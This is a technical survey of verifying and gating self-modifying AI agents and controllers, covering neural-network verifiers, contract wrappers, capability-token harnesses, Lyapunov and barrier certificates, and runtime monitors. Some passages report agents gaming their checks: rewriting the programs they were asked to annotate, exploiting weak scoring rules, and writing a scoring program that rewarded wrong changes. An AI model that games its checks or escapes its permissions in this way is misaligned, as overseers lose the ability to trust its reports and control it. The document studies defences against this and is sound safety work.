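### What the best verifiers can handle

An annual competition measures progress on such proofs. In 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tool combines bound propagation with branch and bound, as in the example above, and searches for the best slopes for its straight lines.

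Some of these problems come from real engineering. One set concerns 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes per problem.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Large language models have hundreds of billions or more, and their architecture, the transformer, is harder to verify. A benchmark for image-classifying transformers used deliberately shallow and narrow networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

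Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. Another benchmark contains classifiers trained specifically to make robustness easier to prove. One of them labels 85 percent of its test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and that tiny changes to the pixels would not alter it for only 60 percent of the images. It ran out of time on 14 percent.

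The properties are also far from what people want to know about an AI agent. In most problems, the verifier must determine whether small changes to one input can change the output. The competition's closest problems to conversation involve chatbots, and some of these concern recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier draws a box around the lists for a sentence and some rewordings of it, then tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

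A gate that relied on these tools would also be subject to their errors. The fourth-place tool gave 94 incorrect results, a count that includes missing counterexamples, and the winner gave one. Some cases are hard to judge because many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while real networks round their numbers. The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate checker could confirm, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would matter most if AI systems wrote their own verifiers. Claude did most of the work on the second-place tool, vibecheck, under its developers' direction over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems with no incorrect results.

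### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Bound propagation doesn't require understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such understanding could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists.

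The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, that means about 16.8 million runs, and each extra place multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof starts from an explanation of the network, for example that it attends most to the largest number. The proof must then bound the errors that could come from everything the explanation leaves out.

The team tried 102 proof strategies. More accurate explanations gave better bounds on accuracy, but small unexplained errors added up and weakened the shorter proofs. This problem would probably be much worse in a large language model, which has many more layers and no comparably complete explanation. Training could also change the mechanism an explanation describes.

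### Putting a contract around every model call

If nobody can prove much about a large model, engineers can still control what the rest of the program accepts from it. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, do this for agents that a language model writes as programs. These programs call other models for parts of their task, and every call has to go through a wrapper with its own precondition and postcondition. The wrapper works as follows:

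1. It builds a prompt and asks the model for an output.
2. A checker tests the output against the postcondition. If the output passes, the wrapper returns it.
3. If the output fails, the wrapper adds the conditions that failed to the prompt and asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The experiments allowed five.
4. If every attempt fails, a fallback program supplies the answer. The fallback calls no model, and a verifier has already proved that its answers meet the postcondition.

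Discarding outputs until one passes is a form of *rejection sampling*. Without the fallback, the wrapper might never have anything to return.

A fallback can be simple. If a call must return a number between two limits, the fallback can return whichever limit is nearer to the last rejected number. If a call must add notes to a program without changing the program, the fallback can return the program with no notes.

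### Why training cannot break the proof

The wrapper returns only answers that passed the checker or came from the verified fallback. Both kinds of answer meet the postcondition, whatever the model's weights are. The proof about the rest of the program uses only the postcondition, so it holds for every possible setting of the weights, including those that training has not yet produced.

One of SEVerA's experiments makes this concrete. The system had to recover the formula √(1.23x) from noisy data. The specification required the recovered function f(x) to be at least x⁰·⁸ when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is 1 or more. The planner, the language model that writes the programs, proposed

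f(x) = a · xᵏ,

where small neural networks choose a between 1 and 1.5 and k between 0.5 and 0.8. Between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so xᵏ ≥ x⁰·⁸. Above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so xᵏ ≥ √x. Multiplying by a can't make the result smaller, because a is at least 1.

Every allowed pair of values therefore meets the specification, and training can search for the pair that best fits the data. The result was a = 1.11 and k = 0.503, which is almost exactly the original formula. The verifier had rejected an earlier proposal, a straight line ax + b with a and b between 0 and 1, because that function could be zero everywhere, which the specification forbids.

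In the induction over versions, a change to the weights needs no gate because every successor it can produce already satisfies S. A change to the program still needs a new proof.

### How SEVerA builds an agent

SEVerA produces its programs in four stages. In the *ideation* stage, the planner designs the wrappers, including their contracts and fallbacks. In the *search* stage, it uses these wrappers in a program written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the *verification* stage, Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the user's specification and reports any failures to the planner, which can then try again. In the *learning* stage, SEVerA trains the models inside the program if their weights are accessible. It rewards them for doing the task well and for meeting their contracts, so that the program uses its fallbacks less often.

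The system repeats this process and keeps the verified program that scores best on the training examples. Banerjee and colleagues compared it with other systems and with a version of SEVerA that ignored the specification:

| Benchmark | Best rival: success | SEVerA, no specification: success | SEVerA, no specification: violations | Full SEVerA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% |
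| DafnyBench | 81.6% | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2% | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | not reported | not reported | 66.0% |

The full system had no violations on any of these benchmarks. In the two Dafny benchmarks, the agent adds loop invariants and other annotations that help Dafny verify a program, but must not change the program itself. In τ²-bench, it handles customer-service requests and must follow company rules, such as those on refunds. In GSM-Symbolic, it turns school maths problems into formulas.

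The specification seems to have made the agents better as well as safer. In the Dafny tasks, an agent can cheat by changing the program to make it easier to verify. The specification blocked this shortcut, so the planner had to find better ways of producing the notes.

Compliance follows from the proof, but the evidence for better performance is weaker. The airline results come from only about 40 test cases and the maths results from about 50. The team fine-tuned a language model only for GSM-Symbolic, where success rose from 53.2 to 66.0 percent and violations stayed at zero.

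The guarantee has drawbacks, too. In the airline tasks, the fallback supplied the final output 21.6 percent of the time, and an agent that used only the fallback would have solved just 5.4 percent of the tasks. In the formula-finding experiments, SEVerA found no program that it could verify for 2 of 35 problems.

### What the checkers leave open

SEVerA's proofs assume that the checkers are correct. People supply these checkers, along with axioms that describe how they behave. One axiom is that the tool for comparing two programs finds no difference between a program and itself. The proofs also assume that Dafny's verifier and the software that translates the finished program into Python are correct.

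A faulty checker is a realistic danger. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents changed the programs they were supposed to annotate, and checkers that compared the programs' text did not detect the changes. SEVerA instead compares the programs' structure. If this comparison had a flaw, the learning stage could train the model to exploit it, as can happen with a flawed proof checker, and SEVerA's proof would still go through for every setting of the weights.

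A correct checker can also test for too little. In τ²-bench, the checker examines each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that break the company's rules. An agent can follow all the rules and still book the wrong flight, so it can have zero violations and a success rate of 52.6 percent. The contracts also cover only conditions that a program can test on a single output. With a record of earlier actions, the checker can test whether a refund went through before the booking changed. To test whether the customer was misled, it would need a program that recognises misleading answers, which someone would have to be able to write.

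### Permissions that an agent cannot extend

A wrapper offers no protection if the agent can remove it. SEVerA rejects any program that calls a model directly, but an agent that can edit its whole harness could also edit that rule. Some designs therefore prevent the agent from editing part of the harness.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon, written in Lean, that controls what agents may do. A human sets an agent's permissions, such as which files it may change and which websites it may contact. When the agent starts, the harness creates a *capability token* for each permission. Any code that reads a file or contacts a website must include the matching token to compile.

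The agent can still give itself new tools. For example, if it often has to search hundreds of files for unfinished work, it can write a Lean program for the search, which becomes one of its tools the next time it starts. The program has to declare what kinds of access it needs, and the harness offers the program to the agent only if the agent already has the tokens for that access. The agent can therefore become more capable without gaining permissions, so its permissions are an invariant.

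Lean's kernel has checked several theorems about this design. An agent can't give itself permissions, and any agent it creates gets no permissions that its creator lacked. A file tool can't accept a path that leads outside the agent's own folders. Under the default settings, the agent can't skip review of an irreversible action that isn't limited by a token.

Other protections rely on ordinary enforcement instead of proof. An automatic check searches the code for forged tokens at every build, but nobody has proved that an agent can't forge one. The theorem about file paths covers only their text, so the harness must check at run time whether a harmless-looking path is a link to somewhere else. The theorem about new tools covers only the functions that a tool names directly. Eisenach and colleagues argue and test, but do not prove, that all these parts together would contain a malicious program.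 They also have to trust Lean, Linux and Git, among other software.

Even a complete proof would only limit the damage the agent could do. If an agent may read a secret key and may also publish files, it can publish the key without exceeding its permissions. The theorems also do not establish whether the agent's work is any good.

### Protection by rules and tests

The runtime in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* also requires a token for every action, but the proof is about a simplified model of the software. The model has 291 possible states, and a program checks that no action happens without a valid token in any of them. To test this checker, the developers give it deliberately broken models, which it has to reject. They also replay records of the runtime's actions through the model, which can reveal differences between the two but can't prove that the code always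 behaves like the model.

That runtime may tighten its own safety rules, but a person has to approve any change that loosens them, which prevents the system from gradually removing its own restrictions. But a mistaken restriction stays in place until somebody intervenes, and many such restrictions could make the system useless.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) relies on access controls and tests to protect a research agent's gate, which screens the changes the agent proposes to itself. The agent can propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills and memory, and even to the procedure it uses to improve itself. It can't write to the *kernel*, which here means the part of the software that holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the gate. The gate checks that a proposal leaves the kernel's files unchanged, then compares the new version of the agent with the current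 one on two sets of tasks.

This separation stops the agent from editing its own scores, but not from exploiting weak scoring rules. Agents exploited them four times, usually within a single round. In another run, an agent wrote a scoring program that rewarded changes in the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks detected this.

There is also little evidence of how well the gate would handle a long series of changes. The agent made only one formal attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected it because it cost too much. The cost rule would allow gradual drift, since each new version may cost up to 1.5 times as much as the current one. After ten accepted changes, the system could cost almost 58 times as much as it did at the start. A fixed limit on total cost would prevent this, for the same reason that the robot's proof uses v² ≤ 2bd and not a rule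 that each new planner may drive only slightly faster than the last.

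## How does hybrid control keep a system stable when its controller is switched?

A limit on each change can still allow unlimited drift, as with the research agent whose running cost could rise by half with every version. Control engineers face a similar problem with machines that switch between controllers. They have worked out how much each switch can disturb a machine, and how often switches can happen, before the disturbances add up.

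### Modes, flows, guards and resets

A *hybrid automaton* is a mathematical model of a hybrid system. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives the example of a thermostat. The variable x is the room temperature and x′ is its rate of change. The automaton has two modes, each with an equation called its *flow*:

- Off: x′ = −0.1x
- On: x′ = 5 − 0.1x

A *guard* is a condition that allows a jump to another mode. The heater may come on once the temperature is below 19 degrees, and may go off once it is above 21. Each mode also has a limit that forces a jump, so the heater comes on at 18 degrees at the latest and goes off by 22. Neither mode alone could keep the room in this range, because the room would cool towards 0 degrees with the heater off and warm towards 50 with it on.

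A jump can also change the variables, which is called a *reset*. The thermostat's jumps don't change the temperature, but Henzinger's model of a railway gate sets a clock to zero whenever a train approaches.

A self-modification is then a jump to a new mode. When the warehouse robot installs a new controller, the flow describes how the robot moves under that controller. The guard is the condition under which the gate allows the new controller to take over, and the reset translates the old controller's state for the new one. The main difference is that a self-modifying system can create new modes, while an automaton's list of modes is fixed.

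### Two stable controllers, one unstable robot

Suppose the robot has two controllers for staying in the middle of an aisle. Let x₁ be its distance from the middle line and x₂ its angle away from the line, in suitable units. Engineers write the two flows as x′ = A₁x and x′ = A₂x, with

A₁ = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] and A₂ = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]].

The first row of each matrix gives x₁′ and the second gives x₂′. Under A₁, for example, x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + x₂. Roughly, the robot drives slowly and steers hard under A₁, while under A₂ it drives ten times as fast and steers gently. Both are stable. Under either one, the robot weaves across the line in cycles of about two seconds, and its errors shrink by 18 percent per cycle.

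Suppose the robot uses A₂ when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign (quadrants 1 and 3 of a graph) and A₁ when their signs differ (quadrants 2 and 4). It then drives fast while pointing away from the line and slowly while pointing back towards it.

On the graph, the state circles the origin. Under A₂ its path is close to an ellipse that is √10 times as long in the x₁ direction as in the x₂ direction. A quarter turn takes half a second, so a robot that starts at (0, 1) reaches the x₁ axis at a distance of

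√10 × e^(−0.05) ≈ 3.

The ellipse for A₁ is long in the other direction, so the next quarter turn takes the robot from (3, 0) to about (0, −9). After a full turn, its errors would be about 82 times as large as at the start, though it would hit a shelf long before then.

Exchanging the two controllers reverses the effect, so each quarter turn reduces the errors to about 0.3 of their previous size. Lin and Antsaklis (2009) point out in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that careful switching can even produce a stable system from unstable controllers. A gate that tested each controller separately would not detect either effect.

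### A quantity that always falls

A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V always falls as the system moves, as energy does in a pendulum with friction, the system approaches the target. Showing this does not require solving the equations of motion.

For A₁, a suitable function is V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂². Its rate of change is

V₁′ = 20x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′ = −2x₁² − 0.2x₂² = −0.2V₁,

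so V₁ decays at a rate of 0.2 per second. For A₂, the function V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² decays at the same rate. But V₁ can rise while A₂ is in use, and V₂ can rise while A₁ is.

A *common Lyapunov function* decreases in every mode, so the system is stable however it switches. The two steering controllers can't have one, because one way of switching between them is unstable. Lin and Antsaklis report that, for a finite set of linear modes, a common Lyapunov function exists if every way of switching is stable.

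This suggests a simple gate that accepts a new controller only if V decays under it at some minimum rate. Engineers choose V in advance and don't need to know what the later controllers will be. Without a minimum rate, each controller could reduce V more slowly than the one before, and the errors might level off above zero.

However, the gate rejects some good controllers. With V₁ as its test, it would accept A₁ and reject A₂, although A₂ is stable by itself. It may also miss a common function that exists, because computers usually search for quadratic functions, which are weighted sums of squares and products, such as V₁. Lin and Antsaklis give an example of two modes that are stable under any switching but have no common quadratic function.

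Another approach is to give each mode its own function. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) proved that a system with finitely many modes stays near its target if it starts near enough and if, whenever it returns to a mode, that mode's function is lower than when the system last left the mode. The weaving robot violates this second condition because it leaves A₂ with V₂ at about 9 and returns half a second later with V₂ at about 820.

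Branicky's stability result requires a finite list of modes. A self-modifying system that never returns to an old version can't violate his condition, because it never has an earlier value to compare, but its errors could still grow with every new version.

### How long to wait between switches

Suppose each mode's function decays at a rate of at least λ. At a switch, the system starts to use the new mode's function, whose value may be up to μ times that of the old one. After a time T with N switches,

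V(T) ≤ μᴺ e^(−λT) V(0).

If the switches are on average τ apart, N is about T/τ, and the right-hand side becomes e^((ln(μ)/τ − λ)T) V(0). This shrinks if

τ > ln(μ)/λ.

With μ = 2 and λ = 0.1 per second, the switches must be more than 6.9 seconds apart on average, because V takes that long to halve and so undo one doubling.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a long enough average time between switches is sufficient for stability. Their condition is N ≤ N₀ + T/τ, where N is the number of switches in an interval of length T, τ is the average time between switches, and N₀ allows for occasional bursts. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove the explicit bound above and extend it to AI agents that adjust or replace controllers. Requiring an average gap between switches is weaker than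 requiring a minimum gap. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give an example of a system that is stable when every gap is at least a certain length but can become unstable when the gaps only average that length.

For the two steering controllers, μ = 10 and λ = 0.2, so the bound is 11.5 seconds. The bound is almost exact here, because a robot that switched every 11.4 seconds, always at the worst moment, would drift slowly away from the line.

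One way to prevent rapid switching is *hysteresis*, a gap between the thresholds for switching in each direction, like the thermostat's gap between 19 and 21 degrees. Hespanha and Morse applied it to a machine whose exact behaviour is unknown. A supervisor compares several models of the machine with the machine's measured output and uses the controller designed for the model that fits best. It switches only when another model fits better by a set margin. They proved that, with suitable settings and bounded noise, all the signals stay bounded even if the switching never stops.

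An AI agent may also keep learning between switches, and it may take time to reason or call tools. Eslami and Yu show that both the learning and the delay reduce the effective decay rate, so the agent must switch less often. They subtract these effects, and that of switching itself, from the decay rate λ. In one simulation, λ was 0.609 per second. Learning reduced it by 0.120, a delay of 0.03 seconds by 0.075, and switching every four seconds by 0.197. This left 0.217, and the system settled. With much faster learning, a longer delay and a switch every 0.4 seconds, the reductions totaled 5.27 and the system diverged. A gate must therefore check the combined effect, since each change might be harmless by itself.

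### Stable but not safe

A stable system can still do harm on the way to its target. With μ = 2, three switches in quick succession can multiply V by eight before it falls again, and the robot may hit a shelf in the meantime. A *barrier certificate* rules out the collision directly. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

1. B is zero or less at the start.
2. B is positive in every unsafe state.
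3. No flow or jump can take B from zero or below to above zero.

For the robot approaching a shelf, B = v² − 2bd works because B ≤ 0 is the braking invariant v² ≤ 2bd, and full braking never raises B.

Jumps need checking too. The successor that carries heavier loads can count on only half the braking, so switching to it halves b from 2 to 1. If the robot is moving at 3 metres per second and is 4 metres from the shelf, the switch raises B from −7 to 1 before the robot has moved.

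If the same B works in every mode, there is no limit on how often the system can switch. Eslami and Yu note that some reinforcement learning methods already use Lyapunov or barrier conditions to restrict controller updates, and a gate could apply the same test. Finding B is difficult, but checking a proposed B is often much easier, and engineers can do this with a logic for hybrid programs.

### Computing every state a system can reach

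*Reachability analysis* computes all the states the system could reach and checks whether any is unsafe, so nobody has to find such a function. In Henzinger's railway example, a train signals its approach 1,000 metres from the crossing and travels at up to 50 metres per second. The controller takes up to u seconds to react, and the gate then takes 10 seconds to close. The question is how large u can be if the gate must be closed whenever the train is within 10 metres.

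The fastest train covers the first 990 metres in 19.8 seconds, so u can be at most 9.8. If a successor controller needed 12 seconds to reason about each train, a train could reach the crossing before the gate closed.

Larger systems need a computer to track whole sets of states. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) describe a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. If the level starts at 50 centimetres and falls for three seconds, it ends up between 38 and 44. If it then rises for two seconds, it ends up between 40 and 50. The computer repeats this kind of calculation until no new states appear.

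For some automata, the search for reachable states keeps finding new ones and never ends. Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system can reach a given state. Henzinger and colleagues showed that it is decidable for a class called *initialized rectangular automata*. Within each mode of these automata, each variable changes at a rate within a fixed range that doesn't depend on the other variables. When a switch between modes changes a variable's range, the system must also reset that variable.

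Without the reset rule, the problem becomes undecidable even for a system of ordinary clocks and one stopwatch that can pause. Henzinger and colleagues proved this by a reduction from the halting problem for simple computers with two counters.

The reset rule excludes many physical systems, because turning the valve doesn't set the water to a new level and installing a new controller doesn't move the robot to a new position. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out a general procedure but not an answer for a particular robot. A time limit also helps in some cases, including systems with stopwatches.

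In practice, tools approximate the states a system can reach. One method replaces complicated motion with a wider range of rates that is easier to analyse. If the resulting larger set of states contains nothing unsafe, the real system is safe too. The method is therefore sound, though it may reject safe systems. Simulation can handle more complicated models but gives a weaker result. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into a grid and simulates the system from sample points in each cell, so it can miss an unsafe path that starts between the samples.

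### When nobody knows the later modes

These methods differ in how much engineers must know before the system starts to change itself:

| Method | What engineers fix in advance | What the gate checks at a change |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Every mode and jump | Nothing for listed modes; a new mode needs a new analysis |
| Multiple Lyapunov functions (Branicky) | A finite list of modes | The mode's function is lower than when the system last left it |
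| Common Lyapunov function | V and a minimum decay rate | V decays at that rate under the new controller |
| Average dwell time | λ and μ for all versions | The new version has a function within these limits, and switches are far enough apart |
| Barrier certificate | B | Neither the new flow nor the jump can take B above zero |

The last three suit the induction over versions because none requires a list of modes. Hespanha and Morse's theorem, for example, allows infinitely many modes if the same limits hold for all of them.

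Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a growing error. Suppose Vₙ = x²/2ⁿ measures the error x of version n. If x² grows by 50 percent with every version, Vₙ still falls by a quarter each time, and a gate that used only Vₙ would show steady progress. Hespanha and Morse avoid this by requiring the functions of any two modes, however far apart in the sequence, to stay within a factor μ of each other.

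Sometimes the safety rules also change while the system runs. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it explores. The engineers list every possible rule in advance and, for each rule, compute a shield that overrides any action that would break it. The robot combines the shields it needs, which took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. The robot keeps using its old shield, which treats everything out of sight as unsafe, until it finds a new one that covers its current state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action available. The proof covers new combinations of the listed rules, but not a new kind of rule.

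### What "energy" could mean for a software agent

These results apply directly to a robot's motion because physics supplies the state and the flow. For a language-model agent, the state would have to include its weights, prompts, memory and files. Nobody has found a function of all these that provably decreases as the agent works.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory as an analogy. It treats the text in an agent's context as its state and proposes keeping the agent's goal within a "stability region", for example by repeating the original task at intervals. This is useful design advice, but the paper doesn't define the region precisely enough to prove that an agent stays inside it.

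*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) suggests a Lyapunov function for an agent's beliefs and preferences, but only as an analogy. It does not present a theorem, because the true state of a deployed system is inaccessible. The function measures the distance from a hypothetical contaminated state, so the agent would get worse as the function's value fell, and stability around that state would be undesirable.

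A more concrete candidate for V is the gap between an agent's expected score and the best it could achieve. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) uses this gap for agents that edit their memories while their weights stay fixed. Suppose each round of edits removes a tenth of the gap on average, while ungrounded notes add at most 0.02. The average gap then settles at or below 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The mathematics is sound, but the two rates are assumptions about the agent's behaviour. *Drift No More?* (2025) derives a similar bound for drift in long conversations and calls it "illustrative rather than universal".

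Measuring drift avoids these assumptions but proves less. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise its answers for up to 20 rounds and calculated an index of how far the answers had drifted in meaning, wording and structure. On 63 questions about truthfulness, the index averaged 0.354, below the limit of 0.44. Even so, the answers broke the rules 170 times, and more than half of these violations were fabrications.

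The dwell-time theorem is especially hard to apply to AI agents. It requires a limit μ on the effect of each change, but deleting the word "not" from a prompt can reverse what an agent does. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such limits may be hard to verify for language models. The theorem also requires the error to shrink between changes. A false instruction in an agent's memory doesn't fade with time, so waiting helps only if some process finds and removes it.

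The research agent whose cost could rise by half at every version is a direct example of the problem. Its μ is 1.5, and nothing in the cost rule lowers the cost between changes, so λ is zero and no waiting time is long enough.

Barrier certificates transfer more easily because they don't require any quantity to decrease. In Amazon's harness, B could be the number of permissions an agent holds beyond those a person granted. B starts at zero, and a gate doesn't need a model of how the agent thinks to reject any change that would raise it.

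## How can one proof cover a controller that keeps learning?

A barrier certificate can cover a controller that nobody has written yet, because it limits what the machine may do without specifying how the controller decides. Engineers can prove such limits in *differential dynamic logic*, which the computer scientist André Platzer created for systems that combine software with continuous motion. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic.

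### A train that must stop in time

Safety claims in the logic usually have this form:

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Ctrl is the controller, and Plant is the physical motion that follows each of its decisions. The star means that the two repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if Init is true at the start, then Safe is true no matter what the controller chooses or how many times it acts and the machine moves.

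Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point d metres ahead. The train travels at speed v. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. The parts of the formula are:

- Init: v²/(2B) ≤ d, so the train can still stop in time.
- Ctrl: brake, or accelerate if vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d.
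- Plant: the train moves with the chosen acceleration for at most T seconds and never rolls backwards.
- Safe: d ≥ 0.

Init is the warehouse robot's v² ≤ 2bd rearranged, and it is again the invariant. Braking preserves it, as it did for the robot, and the condition on accelerating ensures that accelerating does too. In T seconds of acceleration, the train covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + AT. It then needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) metres to stop. If the total is at most d, the train can still stop in time when the controller next decides.

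Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second, with A = 1, B = 2 and T = 1. It may accelerate only if it has at least 20 + 0.5 + 110.25 = 130.75 metres left. With 125 metres left, it must therefore brake, and it stops after 100 metres.

No algorithm can settle every formula of this kind, just as none can settle reachability for every hybrid automaton. People therefore often have to guide KeYmaera X, for example by supplying the invariant.

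### Why the proof survives learning

Ctrl specifies when the train may accelerate, but not when it should. The actions it allows in each state form a *control envelope*, and different controllers can choose differently among them. One might save energy and another time, while a neural network might choose differently after each day's training. As long as a controller stays inside the envelope, every run it produces is also a run of Ctrl with Plant, so the proof covers it.

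A shield checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any action outside the envelope with one from a *fallback controller*, which in the train example brakes fully. The induction over versions then relies on checking each action instead of each change to the controller, so a new version needs no new proof. The guarantee from SEVerA's wrappers likewise holds for all weights, but the train's proof also covers the physical consequences of each output.

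The proof still assumes that Plant describes the train's motion correctly, and nobody can yet write a comparable description for an agent that works with people and software. It also assumes that learning can't change the shield or the fallback controller.

### When a changed system inherits the old proof

Some changes affect more than the controller's choices. Suppose a successor uses a larger neural network that takes two seconds to decide instead of one. With 131 metres left, the old condition allows the train to accelerate. Two seconds later, the train is travelling at 22 metres per second and needs 121 metres to stop, but it is only 89 metres from the stopping point.

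A successor that decides every half second is safe, because the original proof already allows any interval up to one second. In general, a system α *refines* a system β if every run of α is also a run of β. It then inherits β's safety:

if α refines β and [β] Safe, then [α] Safe.

Loos and Platzer built this relation into the logic in 2016, as *differential refinement logic*. Two years earlier, Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer had studied which changes to a hybrid model preserve its proof. They proved that some kinds of change are always safe, and for others they worked out what an engineer still has to prove.

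*Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) reformulates the logic so that a small prover kernel can handle it. It also shows that a computer can decide whether one program refines another within a restricted class of hybrid programs. For changes in that class, a gate could check refinement without human help.

Refinement preserves safety but not usefulness. A controller that forbids every action has no runs, so it refines every other controller. The gate must also check that the new controller always has at least one action available.

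### Checking the real train against the model

The proof is about a model, so engineers need to know whether the real train behaves like it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives run-time checks from the model and proves that any run that passes them is a run of the model. This avoids the errors people could make writing the checks by hand. The checks contain only arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate them quickly while the train is moving.

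A *controller monitor* checks each decision. For the train, it accepts braking, and accepts accelerating if enough distance is left. It also checks that the controller has not changed anything else, so software that overwrote its own speed reading would fail the check.

A *model monitor* also checks whether the measured motion matches the model. For example, after one second of braking from 20 metres per second, the model predicts a speed of 18 metres per second and a travelled distance of 19 metres. If the measurements differ, the proof may no longer apply, and the system switches to its fallback controller.

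Suppose the brakes deliver only 1.5 instead of 2. The shield still brakes at 125 metres, but the train now needs 133.3 metres to stop and overruns by 8.3. After one second, the model monitor detects that the speed is 18.5 instead of 18, but the train is already braking as hard as it can. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if engineers can limit in advance how far the real system may deviate from the model.

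If the engineers had assumed that the brakes might deliver only 1.5, the train would have needed 167.5 metres to accelerate safely, and it would have started to brake early enough. But a train whose brakes did deliver 2 would have had to stay almost 37 metres further back than necessary.

The software that runs the checks could also be wrong. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generated verified executables from proved models and tested them on ordinary robot hardware. They also checked KeYmaera X in another proof assistant, to reduce the amount of software that has to be trusted without proof.

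Even a correct monitor depends on accurate sensor readings. If a camera system estimates a distance of 125 metres as 150, the shield will let the train accelerate. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe the formal specification of correct perception as an open problem.

### Learning inside the envelope

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used these monitors to restrict an agent while it learns. Their method, *justified speculative control*, repeats the following steps:

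1. The model monitor compares the machine's last movement with the model.
2. If they match, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If they don't match, the agent may choose any action. In a refined version, it also earns a reward for reducing the difference between what the model predicts and what the sensors measure.

Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model's equations are accurate, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even during training. In a simple cruise-control simulation, the agent kept the performance benefits of learning.

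Step 3 is harder to justify because the agent has no guarantee until it returns to states that the model describes. The old proof no longer shows which actions are safe, and the extra reward did bring the agent back quickly. But in the meantime, a train with weak brakes could accelerate, while Mitsch and Platzer's fallback would at least keep braking.

### Keeping several models and discarding the wrong ones

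If engineers can't tell which model is right, they can prove a controller safe for each of several candidates. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) let an agent start with several candidate models and take only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observed movement contradicts a model, the agent discards that model and may then have more actions to choose from.

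Suppose the train has 150 metres left, and the candidate values for its brakes are 1.5 and 2. It must brake, because accelerating would be unsafe if the value were 1.5. If its speed falls from 20 to 18 in one second, the controller discards 1.5. The train now has 131 metres left and may accelerate again, because doing so at its new speed requires only 108.75 metres.

The agent stays safe if at least one of its original models is accurate. Measurements never contradict the accurate model, so the agent never discards it, and every action the agent takes is safe under that model. The agent doesn't need to know which model is accurate.

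The agent can also choose actions that distinguish between its remaining models, as long as those actions are safe under all of them. If such an action is always available for every wrong model, the probability that any wrong model remains approaches zero.

The candidates can come from *verification-preserving model updates*, which turn a model and its proof into a new model with a new proof. One update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, makes the controller more cautious to allow for it, and adjusts the proof. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle. This is a form of proof-carrying self-modification, though Fulton and Platzer recommend producing the candidates and their proofs before the system runs, because computing them takes time.

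They tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent had no crashes, compared with 204 under justified speculative control, and earned a higher total reward. This evidence is weaker than the theorem because the team simplified the continuous models for the simulation and translated the monitors into Python by hand.

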